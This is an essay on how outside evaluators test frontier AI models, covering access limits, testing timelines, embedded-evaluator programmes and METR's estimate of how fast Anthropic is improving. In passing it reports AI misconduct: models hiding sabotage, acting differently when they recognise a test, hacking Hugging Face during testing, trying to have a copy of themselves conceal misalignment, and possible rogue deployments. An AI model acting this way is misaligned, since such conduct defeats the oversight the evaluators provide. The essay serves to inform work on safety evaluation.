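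Rare behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An evaluator who runs a model 300 times has a 26% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs, which may be impossible if the runs are long and the developer limits how often evaluators can query the model. Access to token probabilities reduces the number of runs needed, because they show how likely the model was to answer differently.

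Evaluators who can't see a model's reasoning can miss misconduct that the model doesn't mention in its answers. AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in research projects where sabotage had already begun, and found that it actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it to the user. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI had the full reasoning for this model but not for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, which weakens comparisons between them.

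Even a model's reasoning may not show whether it is behaving well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, so they can't run this experiment.

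Developers can also look for awareness of being tested that a model never puts into words. Anthropic found such awareness in Mythos Preview's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, but probes of the model's internals raised the figure to 6.5%. Apollo found written awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or mentioned them less often.

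Shallow access can also produce false positives, where a model looks more dangerous than it is. An evaluator without time to repeat a test may mistake a bug or a lucky attempt for an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol could easily have produced a false positive, because undetected cheating counts as a success.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle faults, such as coding errors or scores that depend on small changes in wording. But repeating a test properly requires the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, and outsiders often can't get all three.

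### Days instead of weeks

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The list is not definitive, because an AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only some of it. It also omits every evaluation whose length nobody published.

| Evaluator | Model | Release | Reported time |
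|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week |
| METR | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| METR | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| AISI and Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |
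| AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | One week, with at least two to three days of red-teaming |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Three working days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | One week |
| Apollo | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | First checkpoint 12 days before release; no formal assessment |

Only the access given for GPT-5 comes close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code gives as an example. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. By AISI's 2024 estimates, its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were enough for automated tests, but not for the usual quality checks and report.

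Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. The refusal was probably more useful to readers than a hurried verdict, because a report of no problems could have reassured people without good evidence.

The testers who spoke to Axios in July 2026 described similar pressure. Some now had days to test a model instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection with capped use, and they ran out of queries before they could finish a large test.

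Harder tests also cost more. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. The new version would have models attack serious flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. If so, an evaluator would still need early access to a model that strong to build the test this way.

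### Secrets inside the evaluator

An evaluator may withhold information about an unreleased model from some of its own staff. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only researchers directly involved in an evaluation know what the model can do, who developed it and when the evaluation is taking place, and only they can query the model and read its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean.

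METR has good reasons for these rules, which it described in February 2026. A leak could damage a developer and end METR's access, and a secret is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. But METR's tasks and methods circulate more widely inside the organisation, so someone writing next year's tasks may not know that an unreleased model can already solve them. The problem is smaller if the same people run evaluations and write new tasks, which is quite possible in a small organisation.

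Researchers who know about an unreleased model could urge their colleagues to write harder tasks without giving a reason, but a sudden request would itself be a hint. METR's guidance warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to something gives information away. It also warns them against forecasting on public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge. As a result, the outsiders who know most about a company's next model can contribute little to public forecasts.

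### Why developers set limits

Theft is the most serious concern, because research cited by Charnock and colleagues suggests that white-box access might let someone recover a model's weights. Developers can reduce this risk by running the evaluator's experiments on their own servers and returning only the results, or by having evaluators work on site. They could also use secure enclaves, protected hardware in which each side can keep its material hidden from the other. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested this method with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Enclaves still handle very large computations poorly, so on-site work or a restricted interface is more practical for now.

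The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is a sensible security rule but hard to apply fairly, because the developer decides what is necessary and evaluators don't know what it has left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. That would give the company an incentive to disclose, much as Grossman and Milgrom expected buyers' suspicion to push sellers to disclose.

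Outside access also takes up engineers' time. Someone has to build secure interfaces, answer questions and negotiate a contract for each evaluation. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person for evaluators and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't have to start from scratch. Apollo proposes giving outside testers access equivalent to what a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. Anthropic, for example, had already built tools to suppress signs of test awareness inside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Giving outsiders a secure way to use these tools would still take work, but much less than building them.

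Launch dates are harder to accommodate, because a month of testing can delay a product by a month. Access to token probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of runs an evaluator needs, but additional internal documents and tools take time to use. The developer may also keep changing the model during a long evaluation. Developers could avoid much of the delay by giving evaluators earlier checkpoints and reserving the last days before launch for checking the final one.

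### Why the final checkpoint comes too late

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks outside evaluators should start testing models during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. He argued that a smart model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during safety testing, before any release decision. An evaluation of the final checkpoint can prevent harm to customers, but by then the developer may have been using earlier checkpoints for weeks.

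METR wants to see more than the finished model for a different reason, which is that a model might learn to hide its misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that appeared to misbehave much less could worry METR more. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported involved the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR considers it impossible to rule out such hiding in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because evaluators would need the deep access to the company's internal systems that embedded evaluators have.

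The Frontier Model Forum argues that open-ended outside assessments are most valuable on models that are close to release or already in use, because earlier findings may reflect quirks of development. This is a good reason to test the final checkpoint too, but not to skip earlier ones. A company deciding whether to let its staff use a model needs evidence about the version they would use, even if customers will later get a different one. Chan agrees that earlier testing would help, along with closer monitoring and more secure test environments, but doubts that any of these can reliably contain a model much smarter than its testers.

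Early access would also give evaluators time to write new tests. Apollo had at most 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6, too few to develop the experiments it wanted. If it had received a checkpoint a month or two earlier, it might have had those experiments ready for the final version.

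## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside an AI developer, with access close to an employee's. Someone who tests a finished model gives it questions and tasks and judges its responses. Embedded staff can also examine checkpoints during training, read records of the work the company's agents did, and ask researchers which results surprised them.

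Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to harm that arises before release, as in the Hugging Face hack, and to risks that depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, an evaluator can't discover by questioning the model whether the developer's monitors miss some of its internal traffic or whether anyone follows up on the alarms.

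Working inside a company also helps evaluators deal with models that behave well because they recognise a test. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also admitted in the announcement that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. So far, companies and evaluators have settled both by contract.

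### A pilot with four companies

METR tried a lighter version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

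The pilot assessed companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to run at regular intervals regardless of release dates. It could therefore cover a model that a company never meant to release, which an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation would miss.

METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. This would require the means, a motive, and an opportunity that existing safeguards left open. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

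METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report itself, though all of them received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. METR called this a meaningful improvement on contracts that had required a company's approval. However, OpenAI's staff still had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June.

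The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. The four named companies all stayed, but a fifth could have withdrawn because it disliked its private report, and readers couldn't distinguish it from a company that METR had never approached. As in Dye's model, companies can stay silent because outsiders don't know whether any evidence exists.

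METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The public report left out several details that supported its main claims without noting their removal. METR also admitted that it had omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It said it made some of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. The choices were all defensible, but together they probably made the public report gentler than the private ones.

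Around the same time, METR also tried closer access on narrower questions. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and published the results in March. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others did not. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the pledge. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

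Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with his own pledge to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Details of the Hugging Face hack had already alarmed people in the field.

The White House Accord, which both companies signed at the end of the month, was weaker on this point because it let a company hire an outside auditor without giving anyone an employee's access.

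### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

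Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove certain sensitive information.

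A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and gave each a separate job.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo access to selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and let it speak to researchers.

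METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run and sample from the run's checkpoints. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

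Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a task's reward without achieving the task's purpose). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and to many transcripts from past training and test runs.

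Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than from the other three assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
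|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | People OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Systems | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
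| Who sets the questions | METR chose its methods for the acceleration assessment; Anthropic could decline requests | Apollo assesses four agreed claims | Transluce reviews an agreed set of tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Sensitive information, but not conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
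| Right to say something was removed | Yes, and whether a finding depended on it | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The contracts have fairly similar redaction terms. Each company can remove evidence, and each evaluator can tell readers about the removal. This is better than METR's spring pilot, in which METR noted only the redactions it thought most important.

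Transluce's contract lets its staff test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it while it stays inside the company, even if they find a dangerous new ability. OpenAI must let the full findings reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions that the company's executives have not resolved. METR, by contrast, was able to use results from Anthropic's unreleased models in a public estimate of the company's progress.

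### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that it had not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

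Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise a worry about the next model with Apollo privately. About six weeks before announcing the programme, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact for reasons that remain in dispute, so employees may well hesitate to approach an evaluator under these conditions.

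Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI when an employee speaks carelessly or is mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. But some of the most useful things employees can tell Apollo, such as a suspicion that a test has stopped working, are hard to establish from documents.

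OpenAI replied to NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers used.

That may be true, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce, which had reason to describe its access generously, wrote that it was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and he thinks it chose good evaluators. Transluce plans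 a follow-up with broader access in 2027, which will be an early test of whether OpenAI is still working towards the pledge.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most detailed example so far of what evaluators can learn from inside a company. The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and ended on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks.

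METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It also received internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. METR was also given the date each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

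As Brinsa points out, METR worked entirely from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It therefore learned how fast Anthropic was improving, but didn't run its own tests for dangerous abilities in these models.

#### The 1.9-fold estimate

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An index of this kind gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them to the scores that models have achieved:

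expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare models that took different benchmarks and measure how quickly C rises over time.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the faster rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval.

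The interval understates the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. The index also has no natural unit, so its results depend on assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and METR said that most of these fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic gained only about a month of extra progress in a year.

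Saturation compounds the problem by making improvements harder to detect. If a is 1, a model that improves from C = D to C = D + 1 raises its score from 50% to 73%. The same improvement starting from C = D + 4 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so its newest models are the hardest to place on the scale.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure may be misleading.

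Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. They based this on benchmarks and other evidence, some of it not public. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This is a fair summary, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how much progress on these tasks carries over to other work.

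Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. He puts an earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's system cards, at about 1.7, and attributes the increase to 1.9 to newer internal models. These unreleased models also led METR to consider a lasting change in the rate more likely than a single jump.

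#### How much of this was due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled, AI would have added about 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be improving at about 1.2 times the old pace. This calculation assumes that the causes of the acceleration don't reinforce one another. They probably do, since a new researcher can do more with a good AI model than without one.

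METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer.

The interviews help explain why. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams.

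In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voting with emoji estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which had criticised Anthropic earlier in the year for relying on a coarse staff survey, treated the polls as very loose evidence. A company can improve its models much more slowly than such estimates suggest, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may spend the time saved waiting for a training run or trying ideas that turn out to be useless.

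METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

#### What METR could not show

According to Bot Mutiny, the key evidence that Anthropic redacted included intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

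The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a particular loss. By Mowshowitz's account, METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anyone trying to predict next year's models needs to know how strong the evidence for this is. Finding no obstacle would be alarming after a careful search but would mean much less after a brief one, and readers have to take METR's word for how careful the search was.

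Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and had no power to insist on continuing. A company may have an innocent reason for dropping such a check, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work. But the check could have shown whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched its public emphasis on safety.

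METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Anthropic's letter to Parliament

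On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious.

Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR read the data correctly, because Anthropic is the only other party that has seen all of it. If METR had badly misread the data, Anthropic could have objected, and would have had an obvious motive to if it feared new regulation. But agreement from the company under assessment isn't independent confirmation, and a company preparing to sell shares may not object to a claim that its products are improving twice as fast.

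White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up rivals, as Anthropic had before. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

These reasons are stronger against publishing the material than against showing it to the committee. Select committees usually publish the evidence they receive, but they can also take it in confidence, and a few members reading a document under supervision are unlikely to pass on a training method. Anthropic might answer that every additional reader adds some risk, and that other parliaments would soon ask for the same access. Even so, it had already shown the material to METR, a small nonprofit in another country. As a result, METR knows more about the pace of AI development than the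 elected politicians who have to decide whether to regulate it.

### Is access enough?

Embedding evaluators has made some of the hidden information available much sooner. METR published its view of Anthropic's progress a week after the assessment ended, whereas its review of the August risk report covered models from mid-July. METR also saw forecasts for a model that did not yet exist. Such forecasts are about the best guide evaluators could have to how hard their next tests should be.

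Other evaluators gained much less. SecureBio or AISI can read that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast and conclude that their tests will stop being useful sooner. But they can't read the redacted forecasts, which METR's confidentiality rules prevent it from sharing. A few people now know much more than they did in the spring, and everyone else has to decide how much to trust them.

How much a favourable report should raise a reader's confidence depends on whether the evaluator would report bad news. Suppose a reader thinks a company's safeguards have a 50% chance of working. A careful evaluator has a 90% chance of reporting that they work if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. A favourable report from this evaluator should raise the reader's confidence to 82%. An evaluator who is afraid of losing access might have a 50% chance of approving safeguards that don't work, in which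 case the same report would justify a confidence of only 64%. When the company has redacted the evidence, a reader can't easily tell these two evaluators apart.

Gyges thinks that METR in particular deserves little trust as a check on Anthropic. He argues that it lacks independence and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

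He is right about authority, as the abandoned check on computing power shows. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here too, since a bank can't cancel its supervisor's visit. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR concluded that Anthropic might have crossed its own early warning threshold, when the company had publicly said less, and METR also told readers that most of the supporting evidence was missing. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have kept quiet about both. Readers have more reason to be cautious about METR's reassuring findings.

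Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published soon after the September pledges, states a separate objection in its title and discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point, telling EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

The acceleration assessment partly supports this objection. After eleven weeks with some of Anthropic's most sensitive data, METR's plausible estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it could only guess at the role of AI. More access would not necessarily have helped, because the benchmarks were becoming less useful and Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on the cause. METR needed better measurements, which someone would have had to start collecting at least a year earlier.

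Before the assessment, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team changed their minds after seeing the company's internal data. Although access left a lot of uncertainty, it was necessary for this finding because nobody could have settled the question by testing a released model.

Repeatability is the harder problem, because another team can't repeat an analysis of data it isn't allowed to see. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to a published standard, AEF-1, which will help readers compare reports but not check the results. A company could go further and give a second evaluator the same confidential material without sharing the first one's conclusions. OpenAI's programme may do this to a limited extent, since Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour in training. If they examine the same run and disagree, readers will learn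 that the evidence supports more than one interpretation, even if OpenAI redacts it.

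## How outsiders decide how hard a test should be

A test can separate stronger models from weaker ones only while the best models pass some of its tasks and fail others. Once they pass nearly all the tasks, the test is saturated, and further improvement barely changes the score. If they fail every task, a dangerous ability can grow for months without changing the score. A new test takes months to build, so evaluators have to set its difficulty for models that don't exist yet or that developers haven't released.

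### Building a test suite

METR's suite of software tasks is a well-documented example. METR started with the threat of AI agents that could automate AI research or escape human control. It then collected tasks that test the skills such agents would need in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR measures how hard a task is by paying experts to attempt it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these experts have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually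 be faster.

METR then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human expert t hours, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

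Evaluators keep checking the tasks long after first releasing them. In version 1.1 of the suite, released on 29 January, METR (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, because some had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. It also added 73, for a total of 228.

Some of these steps have a minimum length. Timing a person on a task takes at least as long as the task itself, however many people METR hires. Running a model through the suite should take about a day, but broken software, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch it to at least one or two weeks. Release dates give a rough idea of how long the whole process takes. METR published the original suite in March 2025, version 1.1 ten months later and a further update almost ten months after that, though its staff were also doing other work during that time.

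### Calculating the hardest task

Suppose an evaluator starts work today and wants a suite that can still measure the best internal models on its last day of planned use. Let P be the public level, meaning the time horizon of the best public model. Let G be the private lead, B the building time, S the period of use and D the time in which the horizon doubles, all in days. The hardest task the suite needs is then

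H = P × 2^((G + B + S)/D)

The best internal model is already G days ahead of the public one. Developers will improve on it for another B days while the evaluator builds the suite, and for S days while the evaluator uses it. Dividing the total, G + B + S, by the doubling time of D days gives the number of doublings.

Suppose the public level is 12 hours and doubles every 105 days, the private lead is 90 days, and the suite takes 270 days to build and is used for 180. Over those 540 days the level doubles about 5.1 times, which multiplies it by about 35. The suite therefore needs tasks of about 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks. An evaluator who ignores the private lead counts only 450 days and chooses tasks of about 234 hours, which are too short by a factor of 1.8. A length of 424 hours is a minimum, because the best model would complete half the tasks of that length and the evaluator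 also needs tasks that it mostly fails.

In this model, a mistake about the rate of progress distorts the estimate more than a mistake about the level developers have already reached. If progress is twice as fast as assumed, the doubling time is 52.5 days instead of 105, and the multiplier rises from about 35 to about 1,250. The hardest task would then take one person roughly 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of work. Much smaller mistakes also matter. An evaluator who knows the private lead exactly but believes the doubling time is 126 days instead of 105 arrives at the same 234 hours as one who ignores the lead.

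Public data leave plenty of room for such mistakes. METR's January figures give a different doubling time depending on where the trend starts:

| Doubling time | Basis | Multiplier over 540 days | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 6.8 | 81 hours |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 17 | 209 hours |
| 105 days | The illustration | 35 | 424 hours |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 67 | 805 hours |
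| 52.5 days | The illustration at twice the pace | 1,248 | About 15,000 hours |

Two evaluators could agree on every model's score and still disagree tenfold about how hard to make the next test suite. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic comes close to the bottom row, which may otherwise look far-fetched. The comparison is loose because that estimate doesn't measure time horizons, and public models already show some of the speed-up.

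The formula also assumes steady growth, but Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Its data come largely from programming and mathematics, however. If the doubling time halved for only the last 180 of the 540 days, the length of the hardest task would rise from 424 hours to about 1,400.

Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people also causes problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was within that range in 2023, with a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by early 2025, with a horizon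 of an hour. Some of the faster growth since 2023 may come from models crossing this range. If so, forecasts based on the shorter doubling times will overestimate how quickly models will master longer tasks.

It isn't clear what a 424-hour task is. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a month-long project splits quite naturally among several people, while an hour of debugging can't be usefully split. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour pieces might therefore complete much larger projects without any new ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. Even so, an evaluator who reaches 424 hours by joining ten smaller jobs hasn't necessarily made a harder test.

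### How METR's suite reached its ceiling

METR knew in January 2026 that version 1.1 of its task suite had few tasks the newest models couldn't do. The update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The best model it had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

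On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the suite could not reliably measure longer horizons.

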